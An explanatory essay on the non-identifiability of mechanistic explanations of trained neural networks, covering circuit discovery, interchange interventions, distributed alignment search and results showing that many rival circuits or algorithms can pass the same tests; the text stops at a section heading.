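# Non-identifiability of mechanistic explanations of a fixed trained network

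## A trained network, its planted generator and the tests for an explanation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network turns inputs into outputs by studying the steps inside it. Researchers seldom know what algorithm to look for in an ordinary language model, so many of them build a case in which they do. They write a grammar, an automaton or a causal graph, called the *planted generator*, and use it to generate a large dataset. They then train a network on that data alone and check whether the network now contains the generator.

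Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran this experiment with context-free grammars. A context-free grammar is a list of rewriting rules. In theirs, a root symbol expands into two or three symbols, each of those expands into two or three more, and so on until the string is finished. The training data contains only the finished strings, so the earlier symbols are hidden. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote seven main grammars, with strings of up to 729 symbols, and trained a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) the size of GPT-2 small to predict the next symbol. The harder grammars are so ambiguous locally that a parser needs dynamic programming, which means working out which hidden symbols could have produced each short stretch, storing the answers, and combining them into answers for longer stretches.

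They then fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal states, to recover the hidden symbols above each position. On the hardest grammar, it was right 86 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the level of the tree, compared with 45 to 71 per cent on a network with random weights. Attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between positions, also tended to link the ends of neighbouring subtrees, as dynamic programming would require.

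These results did not show which algorithm the network runs. There are "exponentially many" ways to carry out the dynamic programming, and Allen-Zhu and Li write that it is hard to single out the one the transformer follows. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) makes a more definite claim than their 2023 paper did. It cites that paper among the research showing that transformers approximately implement the inside algorithm, a particular dynamic program for grammars.

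Causal graphs can replace grammars. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trains a GPT-style network of 25.7 million parameters on data from random causal graphs, most with 5 to 12 variables. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes how to extract a graph from a trained transformer, using either gradients or the effect of shifting each input by one standard deviation. Researchers were already extracting finite-state automata from recurrent networks in the 1990s, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

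Such experiments involve two inferences that are easy to confuse. The first is from data to generator. Different generators can produce the same distribution of data, a relation called data-level equivalence here, and a finite training set narrows down the generator even less. For example, the training sentences in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) fit both a rule about hierarchical structure and a rule about linear order. The second inference is from network to explanation. The network is fixed and open to any experiment, but different explanations of it may pass the same tests equally well (explanation-level equivalence). What follows is mainly about the second inference, but it returns to the data later because researchers would like to claim that the network computes using its planted generator's own variables and steps. This claim, called the *containment claim* here, depends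 on both inferences.

### What a network computes, and where

A mechanistic explanation gives an algorithm and states where in the network each of its steps happens. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these two claims the "what" and the "where". For a vision network that recognises rectangles, an explanation might state that some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part performs a logical AND over four right angles. It would also have to identify the neurons for each step and say which of their activations count as "right angle present".

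Researchers who start with the "where" look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's components and connections that produces the behaviour in question and contains at least one path from input to output. They often use *ablation*, which means removing a component's contribution, usually by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, and running the network again. If the behaviour persists, they can leave the component out of the circuit.

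*Circuit error* measures how good the result is. It is the share of inputs on which the circuit, run without the rest of the network, disagrees with the whole network:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which the two agree) / (inputs tested)

The exclusive-or function has four possible inputs, so a circuit that agrees with the network on three of them has an error of 0.25. When the output is a probability distribution over many words, researchers may instead measure the distance between the network's distribution and the circuit's. Even if the error is zero, researchers still have to work out what the neurons in the circuit compute.

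Researchers who start with the "what" write down an algorithm and then search the network for places where its variables could be encoded. They test these places by swapping activations between inputs.

### One swap, worked through

The usual teaching example is the hierarchical-equality task. The input is four objects, and the correct output is the truth value of (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4), which is True if both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm computes the left equality, Y1, and the right equality, Y2, then compares them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) also test two alternatives. One computes only Y1 and then does everything else in a single step. The other only copies x1 and leaves all the computation to the final step. All three algorithms give the right answer on every input, so observing a network's ordinary outputs cannot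 distinguish them.

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of the network's internal state on one input, the base, with the state it has on another, the source. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Causal Abstraction* with the base (△, △, △, □) and the source (□, △, △, △). On the base, Y1 is True and Y2 is False, so the answer is False. On the source, Y1 is False and Y2 is True, so the answer is also False. Giving the base run the source's Y1 makes both equalities False. They now agree, so the algorithm's answer becomes True.

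To test the network the same way, the researcher runs it on the source and records the activations of the neurons that supposedly hold Y1. She then runs it on the base, overwrites those neurons with the recorded values, and runs the later layers. The swap succeeds if the output is True. This pair is a good test because both inputs give False without the swap, so a network that simply copied the source's answer would fail.

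*Interchange-intervention accuracy*, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network's output is the one that the algorithm predicts. Imagine a network in which the neurons that someone has assigned to Y1 really hold just the first shape, x1, while the later layers work out the answer from it and the other three shapes. A swap then replaces x1 and nothing else:

| Base | Source | Algorithm after swapping Y1 | Network after the swap | Match |
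|---|---|---|---|---|
| (△, △, △, □) | (□, △, △, △) | True | True | yes |
| (△, △, △, □) | (□, □, △, △) | False | True | no |
| (□, □, △, △) | (△, □, □, △) | False | False | yes |
| (△, □, △, △) | (□, □, □, △) | True | True | yes |

Three of the four swaps match, so the IIA is 0.75 even though the explanation is wrong about those neurons. A score from so few swaps is very weak evidence. With three possible shapes there are 6,561 pairs of base and source, and this network would match on 3,645 of them, for an IIA of about 0.56.

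IIA approximates a relation called *causal abstraction*. An algorithm abstracts a network if intervening on the network and translating the result into the algorithm's terms always gives the same outcome as translating first and making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. The strict definition covers every intervention on the algorithm, but in practice researchers swap in only values that some actual input produces. This tests a weaker relation, which Sutter and colleagues call "input-restricted".

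### Alignment maps and the search for one

So far each variable has had its own group of neurons, but variables can also share neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that computes logical AND. Its hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees to give the values of two neurons, h1 and h2. The network then computes h1 + h2 − 1.8 and answers True if the result is above zero. On the input (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94 and the result is −1.2, so the answer is False. On (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28 and the result is 0.08, so the answer is True.

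Suppose h1 holds the first input. Then copying h1 from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) should change the answer to True, but the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is False. If the researcher first undoes the rotation, the new first coordinate is exactly the first input. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives 0.08, which is True. Every swap succeeds in these coordinates. Both tests use the same network; only the description of its hidden layer differs.

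That rotation is an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations so that the algorithm's variables can be located and swapped. It must be invertible so that the altered coordinates can be converted back into ordinary activations and returned to the network. Sutter and colleagues compare three kinds of map, each reflecting a different hypothesis about how networks store information. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged. A linear map, in their case an orthogonal matrix, rotates or reflects the activations, so a variable may lie along any direction and share its neurons with others. A non-linear map, which they build as an invertible neural network, can also separate variables that no rotation could.

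Nobody can guess the right rotation in all but very small layers, so the 2023 alignment paper introduced *distributed alignment search*, which finds it by gradient descent. The researcher first picks a layer and decides which of the new coordinates will hold each variable. The remaining coordinates hold activity that corresponds to no variable in the algorithm, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) treats this activity as irrelevant to behaviour. The researcher must choose the number of coordinates for each variable by trial and error, so *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns that number along with the rotation.

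Next the researcher draws many pairs of base and source, makes each swap in the algorithm, and records the algorithm's answer as the target. To make the same swap in the network, she maps both runs into the new coordinates, copies the variable's coordinates from source to base, maps back, and runs the remaining layers. When the network's output differs from the target, gradient descent adjusts the map but not the network's weights. The map's final IIA should be measured on swaps that the search has not used, as Sutter and colleagues do. The original table for hierarchical equality gives IIA on the training swaps, from the best of three runs, so its figures are somewhat high.

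In a trained network with 16 neurons per layer, the search for both equalities reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer, 0.57 in the second and 0.50, which is chance, in the third. The best alignment restricted to whole neurons reached 0.73. Geiger and colleagues concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

Their other experiment shows why a perfect score alone would not support such a claim. They trained BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs from it by a single word, and looked for a variable recording whether one of the differing words entails the other. The IIA was again 1.00, but a further search split that variable's coordinates into a part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The variable was recording the two words separately rather than the relation between them. The same check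 on the equality network found no such split (about 0.5), and the conclusion about that network depends on this check as much as on the 1.00.

### When an explanation is identifiable

Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if, under a stated set of assumptions, no two parameter values give the same distribution of data. Suppose y = a · b · x. Observations of x and y determine the product ab, but no number of them can determine a and b separately, because a = 2 with b = 3 gives the same predictions as a = 1 with b = 6. An extra assumption, such as a = 1, would make both identifiable. Without one, a and b can be identified only up to a notion of sameness, which here treats two pairs as the same if one is a rescaling of the other that leaves the product unchanged.

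Méloux and colleagues extend the term to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets fixed standards of validity. The analogy with statistics is odd because a statistician usually lacks access to the process behind the data, whereas a researcher with a trained network has every weight and can set any activation to any value. In that sense she already has a complete and unique causal account, but it consists of millions of numbers that nobody can follow. Only the simplified account she puts in its place can fail to be unique.

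Two explanations can both pass without conflicting, because they may concern different behaviours or one may be coarser. In a 32-neuron version of the equality network, the algorithm with both equalities and the algorithm with only the left one each reached 0.99 in the first layer. Dropping Y2 from the fuller algorithm gives the shorter one, so both can be true. Méloux and colleagues count explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible when they simplify in the same way but give different algorithms or place one algorithm in different parts of the network. In networks small enough to list every candidate, they found incompatible explanations with perfect scores on every test they tried.

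Researchers have responded to findings of this kind in four ways. Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction is uninformative unless we specify how networks encode information, because a flexible enough alignment map will fit any algorithm to nearly any network. Others hold that suitable restrictions on the map, or on what counts as an explanation, do identify a real mechanism. A third group argues that the seemingly competing circuits are partial views of one mechanism. Pragmatists don't require an explanation to be unique and ask only that it make falsifiable predictions and help people control the network.

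## The case that standard tests leave many explanations standing

Researchers usually search a network for a circuit or an alignment with a high score, then describe the one they find as the mechanism behind the behaviour. Méloux and colleagues point out that this practice assumes a behaviour has only one explanation. They tested the assumption on networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation.

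Their argument is strong because the search is exhaustive. They fix a behaviour and the tests that interpretability researchers use, list every candidate explanation, and keep those with perfect scores. The tests identify a mechanism only if one explanation remains. When several remain, a better search cannot help, because the list is already complete, and the scores cannot separate them, because all are perfect. Searches of large networks tend to return a single circuit, but this does not show that no other circuit would pass. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe most algorithms for finding circuits as heuristic or approximate, and an algorithm that stops at its first good answer gives no information about the others.

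### Two strategies and four questions

Méloux and colleagues call the two search strategies *where-then-what*, which starts from a circuit, and *what-then-where*, which starts from an algorithm and scores each placement of it in the network by IIA. In their experiments, interpreting a circuit means assigning a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron. An assignment passes as consistent if the gates, applied in order from the inputs to the output, give the values that the neurons' activations represent.

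Each strategy can fail to give a unique answer in two ways, and all four failures occurred in the experiments. With where-then-what, more than one circuit may have zero error, and a single circuit may have more than one consistent interpretation. With what-then-where, more than one algorithm may align perfectly with the network, and a single algorithm may align with it in more than one place.

### The search through an XOR network

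The main example is exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and a single output. It has 18 connections (6 + 9 + 3), so there are 262,144 ways to choose which to keep, few enough to try them all.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero error in one network. They then listed each circuit's consistent gate readings and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in all. These counts depend heavily on the network. Another network they report had 59 circuits but 114,230 readings, more than 1,900 per circuit.

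For the other strategy, they tried only two algorithms for XOR and found a total of 159 mappings with perfect IIA. All 159 were minimal, meaning that none included unnecessary neurons.

### How one neuron can be two gates

The number of readings is surprising until one works through a case. A logic gate outputs 0 or 1, but a neuron's activation can take many values. To read a neuron as a gate, the researcher picks a threshold and counts activations above it as 1 and activations below it as 0. For one neuron in their study, Méloux and colleagues list two thresholds that work, −0.003 and 0.321:

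| The neuron's two inputs | Activation | Read with threshold −0.003 | Read with threshold 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | between the two | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | between the two | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND | NOR |

With the lower threshold, the neuron gives 0 only when both inputs are 1, so it is a NAND gate. With the higher threshold, it gives 1 only when both inputs are 0, so it is a NOR gate. The weights and activations are the same in both columns.

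The rest of the circuit has to fit whichever gate the researcher picks. In a small XOR network, for example, a neuron like this one might receive x1 and x2 directly, alongside a second neuron with the opposite pattern, whose activation is lowest on (0, 0), higher on (0, 1) and (1, 0), and highest on (1, 1). The second neuron can be read as OR or as AND, so the pair has four possible readings. NAND with OR works, because XOR = AND(NAND, OR). NOR with AND also works, because XOR = NOR(NOR, AND). The other two combinations fail because each pairs a gate with its own negation. NAND with AND would not distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1), and NOR with OR would not distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 1). The consistency test removes half the readings, but the two that remain assign different gates to every neuron, including the output. With six hidden neurons such choices multiply, which makes hundreds of readings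 per circuit less surprising.

One might suspect that the trouble comes from the thresholds. *Paper Spotlight* (2025), a blog post about the study, has an example that does not depend on them, because its neurons are always very close to 0 or 1. There are three hidden neurons: h1 copies x1, h2 copies x2, and h3 computes AND(x1, x2). The output is 1 when

h1 + h2 − 2h3 > 1/2

In the post, two students explain this network. Alice groups the left side as (h1 − h3) + (h2 − h3). Her first group is 1 when x1 is on and x2 is off, and her second is 1 in the reverse case. The sum exceeds 1/2 if either group is 1, so she concludes that the output neuron is an OR gate. Bob adds 1 to both sides and groups the terms as (1 − h3) + (h1 + h2 − h3) > 3/2. His groups are NAND(x1, x2) and OR(x1, x2), and both must be 1 for the sum to exceed 3/2, so he concludes that the output neuron is an AND gate.

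Interchange interventions cannot settle the dispute. Swapping Alice's first group, with (0, 1) as base and (1, 0) as source, makes both of her groups 1. Their sum is 2, so the network outputs 1, as her OR gate predicts. Swapping Bob's first group, with (1, 1) as base and (0, 0) as source, also makes both of his groups 1, so the network again outputs 1, as his AND gate predicts. Every other swap succeeds too, because the output depends only on the sum of the two groups and the threshold is in the right place for each student's gate. Both explanations therefore have an IIA of 1.00, given a linear alignment map for each.

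The output neuron is neither an OR gate nor an AND gate. It adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, and OR and AND are two ways to summarise that. But this description goes back to the weights, which the explanation was meant to replace with something simpler. When Alice and Bob replace the weights, they name different intermediate steps.

### Wider networks, more tasks and handwritten digits

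When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several gates at once, by contrast, lowered the counts, probably because the extra gates leave fewer neurons and connections idle. This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that realistic networks will be less ambiguous because they perform many tasks. But the explanations were still not unique. Changing the noise in training or the loss at which training stopped did not make them unique either, as Méloux and colleagues note in their summary of the work.

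They also went beyond Boolean tasks and trained a network on images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They found 3,209 valid circuits in a small sub-network of that network.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a later study of small Boolean networks, also found that larger hidden layers had significantly more equivalent circuits. It tested whether training can make a network less ambiguous, but L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and pushes many towards zero, and orthogonalisation both correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Task complexity was a much better predictor. On simpler tasks, the networks collapsed to one causal pathway with more and more redundant circuits, which suggests that a network can have many circuits without having many different mechanisms.

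Three papers report rival circuits in language models too: *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), *All Circuits Lead to Rome* and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026). The first casts doubt on whether the circuits are different mechanisms.

### Circuits inside circuits, and the sparsest one

Some of the numbers make the problem look worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues filtered their mappings for minimality but not their circuits, so if a circuit has zero error and adding a useless connection leaves the error at zero, both versions count. The 85 circuits therefore include some nested in others. This also inflates the count of 45,543 readings, which they obtained circuit by circuit.

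A toy network that Hadad and colleagues use for another purpose shows how much nesting can inflate a count of working circuits. It has six components, and its output is the XOR (⊕) of all six. Component v1 gives x2, v2 and v3 each give x1, v4 and v5 each give x1 ⊕ x2, and v6 always gives 0. Everything except v1 cancels out, so the network outputs x2. Of the 64 subsets of components, 16 give the right answer on every input, but 11 of these contain a smaller working circuit. The other five are v1 alone and the four pairs that combine one of v2 and v3 with one of v4 and v5. These five are genuine alternatives, and v1 shares no component with any of the pairs.

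It would be natural to choose the sparsest circuit, the one with the fewest components. Researchers commonly regard smaller circuits as easier to interpret, so they would lose nothing by the rule. But "minimal" can mean several things, and Hadad and colleagues distinguish four. In the toy network they come apart as follows:

| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | A circuit that meets this requirement but no stricter one |
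|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is such that removing it breaks the circuit | all six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The usual greedy search removes one component at a time for as long as the circuit still works. At best this guarantees a locally minimal circuit, so the sparsest circuit a researcher reports may be much larger than the smallest one that works. In the toy network, the search can remove v6, but then it has to stop at five components because removing any one of them changes the answer.

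Even if she can find the true minimum, which is unique here, it misdescribes the network in one respect. If v2 broke and always output 0, the whole network would output x1 ⊕ x2, but v1 alone would still output x2. The smallest circuit reproduces the network's outputs but leaves out some of what they depend on. Preferring it assumes that the network's mechanism is the smallest one that could produce its outputs, but trained networks often have redundant parts.

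In other networks, several circuits can tie for smallest. Even without a tie, the researcher would still have to interpret the smallest circuit, and in the XOR network each circuit had hundreds of interpretations on average. Sparsity is a rule for choosing among circuits, so it can't decide between Alice's and Bob's interpretations, which are of the same circuit.

### The same algorithm in two places

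The objection about nesting doesn't apply to the 159 mappings, because they were all minimal. But they involve only two algorithms, so they differ mostly in where they locate an algorithm in the network.

Two explanations that place a value in different layers can both be right if the first hidden layer computes the value and the second carries it forward. Some of the 159 mappings may differ in this way. But location is half of a mechanistic explanation, and an engineer who wants to monitor one variable, or edit it without disturbing the others, has to know which neurons to read or change. Any mapping that works may be enough for her, and Méloux and colleagues accept that someone who only wants prediction or control may not need a unique explanation. They think the lack of one is a problem, though, for anyone who expects an explanation to provide understanding.

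For a reader who cares only about which algorithm the network implements, and not where, the 159 mappings reduce to two algorithms. That result is much less dramatic but still leaves more than one explanation.

### Deleting components outright

The circuit counts also depend on how the researcher removes the rest of the network. Méloux and colleagues use a crude method, deleting the other components so that they contribute nothing. A neuron might have an activation of 0.9 on every input. It carries no information about the input, but the next layer has adapted to receiving 0.9, so deleting the neuron may break a circuit that would have worked with the constant left in place. A circuit can also work only because zero happens to be a convenient value. Hadad and colleagues report that critics have called zeroing arbitrary, since the network may never have encountered such values in training.

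There is direct evidence that such choices matter for language models. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* re-examined three circuits from earlier research and found that their scores were highly sensitive to the details of the ablation. Removing components in a different way would probably have changed the figure of 85, perhaps by a lot, though it is hard to say in which direction.

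Hadad and colleagues propose a much stricter test, in which the circuit's output must stay within a set tolerance of the whole network's for *every* combination of values that the removed components could take as the input varies over a continuous region. They use software for verifying neural networks to prove that a circuit passes. In their experiments on vision models, tiny perturbations broke circuits that researchers had checked only on samples. Some of the 85 circuits in the XOR network would very likely fail this test. But proving that one circuit passes doesn't rule out others, and all five of the smallest alternatives in the toy network above match the whole network exactly.

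In any case, the objection applies to only half of the study. The what-then-where experiments swap in activations that the network produces on other inputs instead of deleting anything, and they still yielded 159 perfect mappings.

### Testing circuits on new inputs

The most serious weakness of the XOR experiment may be that XOR has only four inputs. There are just 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, so a circuit that computed one of them at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of being correct. IIA is not much more demanding here, with only 16 pairs of base and source. Perhaps the rival explanations pass because the tests check so few cases. The counts fall when a network learns several gates, which is consistent with this, since each extra gate adds four more answers to get right.

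A 2026 forum series, *Which Circuit Is It?*, used a more extensive set of tests. It trained a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each on XOR, adding noise to the inputs during training. Several subsets of neurons, or circuits, reproduced the network's answers on the four standard inputs. The series then compared these circuits with the whole network on noisy versions of those inputs and on inputs far outside the training distribution, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1). It also compared the raw numbers that the network converts to 0 or 1, which can differ even when two circuits give identical answers. The two leading candidates, #34 and #44, remained tied. The third post, *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, describes both as behaving like the full network under noise and outside the distribution.

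When the network was trained almost without noise, the new inputs separated some circuits, but the rankings conflicted. Circuit #44 was more robust to noise than #47, while #47 did better far from the training data. Some circuits outperformed the whole network. The series suggests that this happened because four exact points don't determine how the network should behave between or beyond them. Its behaviour there is an accident of training, so a circuit that matches it is poor evidence about mechanism. Based on only a couple of trained networks in a toy setting, the series also suggests that tests on new inputs are more reliable when the network has closely learned the function that generated its data.

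The third post looked inside the network by changing the activations of individual neurons, which helped more. When it set neurons inside the circuit to values within their normal range, #34 tracked the whole network slightly better than #44. Changing neurons outside the circuit should have made no difference. It made very little when the values stayed within the normal range, but extreme values broke both circuits, so the neurons that each explanation had left out as irrelevant could still alter the behaviour.

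The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swapped activations between two runs of the network, treating the circuit as one unit and everything outside it as another. Putting the circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run should restore the clean answer, and putting its corrupted activations into a clean run should destroy it. Several circuits passed both tests perfectly. The post then swapped the activations outside the circuit. Clean activations from outside the circuit should not be enough to restore the clean answer in a corrupted run, and corrupted ones should not destroy it in a clean run. On these two tests, circuit #34 scored higher than every other circuit.

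So deletion and simple agreement on outputs had made the candidates seem more numerous than they were, at least among sets of neurons. But #34 is only a set of neurons, and different selections of connections among them give different circuits. The post compared the leading selections, some of which are not contained in one another, and they all scored the same. This is perhaps to be expected, because the selections share their neurons, so swapping the neurons' activations is the same experiment for each of them. To choose between them, the post proposes comparing the network's weights instead of its activations.

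## The case that causal abstraction fits any algorithm unless the encoding is restricted

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations of particular small networks, and the counts varied greatly between networks. Sutter and colleagues instead prove that if researchers may use any alignment map, then under five assumptions every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. A perfect IIA would then give no information about which algorithm the network runs.

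Researchers loosened the definition of causal abstraction in stages. Constructive abstraction, as *Parasite Features* (2026) defines it, requires a set of neurons for which every swap has the predicted result. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) recounts how distributed alignment search replaced sets of neurons with linear subspaces. The rotation this method uses is still a very restricted map, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues ask what happens when the map only has to be invertible and work on one layer at a time.

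### The theorem and its assumptions

The five assumptions are, in plain words:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text, because there are finitely many strings of each length, and for digital images.
2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs always give different activations, however small the difference.
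3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, there is some setting of the layer's activations that makes the later layers give that answer.
4. The algorithm fits into the network in the right order. Each variable can have a neuron to itself, variables that depend on others come in later layers, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task, so it gives the right answer on every input.

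If all five hold, there is an alignment map under which the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange intervention. "Any algorithm" here means any algorithm that gives the right answers on the network's task, whatever its intermediate steps. The theorem covers only the weaker, input-restricted relation, but that is the one researchers test in practice.

The second assumption is probably the most demanding. ReLU, a common activation function, can erase the difference between two inputs because it turns every negative number into zero. A narrow layer can also erase it. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights keeps all the information about its input with probability 1 if its numbers have unlimited precision. For trained networks, they rely on experiments rather than proof. They ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a network trained on hierarchical equality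 and found no two with the same hidden state, and nine repetitions gave the same result. The third assumption can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, but they cite research suggesting that real models can still produce nearly every word.

None of the five assumptions concerns how the network solves the task, so the theorem would apply whether the network had learned a sensible algorithm or a huge table of answers.

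### How the proof builds the map

The proof is easiest to follow on a small case, such as hierarchical equality with three possible shapes. This task has 81 inputs, numbered from 1 to 81. In this example, a layer of the network has two neurons, and the algorithm has one variable, Y1, for the left equality. The researcher needs an invertible map from the two neurons to two new coordinates, where the first holds Y1 and the second is spare.

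She starts with the hidden states that ordinary inputs produce, and by the second assumption there are 81 different ones. She maps the hidden state for input 1 to the point (1, 1), the one for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Each coordinate alone now identifies the whole input. The first coordinate therefore determines Y1, because she can look up whether the left pair matches in the input with that number.

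Next she considers a swap in which the base is input 17, (△, △, △, □), and the source is input 42, (□, □, △, △). Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives the point (42, 17). No ordinary input produces this point, because every ordinary input has the same number in both coordinates. So the map does not yet connect (42, 17) to any hidden state, and she is free to choose one.

The point also identifies its source as input 42 and its base as input 17, which is all she needs to work out the algorithm's answer. Y1 is True in the source and the right pair doesn't match in the base, so the answer after the swap is False. By the third assumption, the later layers turn some hidden state into False. She declares that (42, 17) corresponds to that state. When she makes the swap and maps back, the network outputs False, which matches the algorithm's answer. She then does the same for the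 other 6,479 points that mix two different inputs.

To be invertible, the map must send different points to different hidden states. A neural network's output changes continuously with its activations, so if the later layers turn one hidden state into a clear False, they also turn all sufficiently close states into False. Even a tiny region of this kind contains uncountably many states. The inputs and the points that swaps can produce are countable, so there are always unused states left. The rest of the space can be matched up in any way that keeps the map one-to-one.

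Without a swap, input 17 goes to (17, 17) and back to its own hidden state, and the network gives the right answer because it solves the task. With more variables and layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer. The spare coordinates carry a record of earlier swaps forward, so the algorithm's answer remains determined at each step.

Suppose a colleague prefers the algorithm that only copies the first object, x1. She can use the same network, layer and numbering. For the swap above, her algorithm replaces the base's first △ with the source's □, which gives (□, △, △, □). Neither pair matches, so the answer is True. She therefore connects (42, 17) to a hidden state that yields True. Both researchers now have an IIA of 1.00 across all possible swaps, although their algorithms predict opposite answers on this one. Their explanations differ because they wrote different tables of correspondences.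 The construction requires only that the earlier layers keep inputs distinguishable and that the later layers can produce each answer.

Such a table satisfies the definition, although no one would accept it as an explanation. To rule it out, researchers have to add a condition to the definition.

### Three algorithms and three kinds of map

The proof shows that a map exists but gives no reason to think that gradient descent would find one, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing power. Their main test was the hierarchical equality task, with random vectors in place of shapes. The trained network they used had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was right on more than 99 per cent of ordinary inputs. Each layer of their non-linear maps computes a vector from one half of the coordinates and adds it to the other half, so subtracting that vector undoes the step.

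| Algorithm | Identity map | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | generally the worst | good at first, much lower in the third layer | close to perfect in all layers |
| Left equality only | generally the worst | good at first, much lower in the third layer | close to perfect in all layers |
| Copy the first object | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

Linear maps gave results similar to those of the original alignment study, which had found the two equalities in the first layer but not in the third. That pattern disappeared with non-linear maps. The third layer may contain the equalities in a form that no rotation can separate, or the non-linear map may have computed them from whatever information the layer still held, and IIA is the same in both cases.

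A further experiment is more telling, because the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. The task was to compute

(x1 = x2 and x3 = x4) or (x3 = x4 and x5 = x6)

One algorithm computes the two bracketed conditions and joins them with OR. Another computes whether x3 = x4 and whether at least one of the other pairs matches, then joins the results with AND. Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, one to use each algorithm. They included swaps in the training so that particular neurons in each network's second layer had to hold its algorithm's variables.

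With identity and linear maps, IIA in the second layer was higher for the algorithm each network had learned. Both networks scored perfectly on their own algorithm, while the first scored about 0.75 on the other algorithm and the second about 0.65. With the non-linear map, the gap almost disappeared in the first network, and both algorithms scored perfectly in the second. A researcher with only the non-linear scores could not have told which algorithm either network had learned.

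This is the closest the experiments come to the theorem. The networks solve the task, both rival algorithms give the right answers, and gradient descent found maps that fit both. The success of the restricted maps is weaker evidence than it looks, because the training placed each variable in its own neurons. Unlike training on ordinary data, this guaranteed an encoding that identity and linear maps could recover.

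### Alignment with networks that cannot do the task

The theorem does not apply to the networks in the best-known results. Sutter and colleagues took a randomly initialised equality network and fitted maps for the algorithm with both equalities. The most powerful map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in the first layer. During training, simpler maps gradually came to match the most powerful one.

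They then studied language models on indirect object identification, a common task in interpretability research. The model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced, then outputs the other person's name. If the researcher replaces this variable's value with the value from a text in which the first person is the giver, the predicted answer for the mango text changes to "Kristi".

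The models came from Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training, and had 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with non-linear maps in the middle layer, the alignment was perfect in randomly initialised models of every size. After full training, the two smaller models could still be aligned, but less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models saturate late in training, with their hidden states pointing in increasingly similar directions, which makes the information harder for the map to extract.

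The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task at around step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers had near-perfect IIA at every step, including step zero. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later, and the linear map came close only in the fully trained model, roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

A network that fails at a task can still agree with an algorithm that solves it, because IIA scores only the runs with swaps. Without a swap, applying an invertible map and then its inverse restores the original hidden state, so an untrained model still fails on ordinary inputs. A swap creates a new hidden state, and the map can be trained so that this state produces the required answer. The untrained model preserves the names and their order, the map computes who gave the mango to whom, and the model's later layers only have to respond to the state they receive.

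The way these maps trained fits this account. For the smallest Pythia model with random weights, the map's error stayed level from about step 4,000 to about step 6,000, then suddenly dropped. Networks sometimes show the same pattern when they learn a task after a long period of apparent failure, so the map may have learned the task that the model had not.

These results show that a high IIA can come entirely from the map, but they do not confirm the theorem. Sutter and colleagues assume a network that solves the task because, they say, an algorithm that solves the task cannot abstract a network that doesn't. By the definition, then, the random networks are not examples of causal abstraction, and a researcher could exclude them by checking their accuracy without swaps. That check would not have excluded the two networks in the previous experiment, which solved their task almost perfectly and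 still fitted both algorithms.

### The algorithm that did not fit

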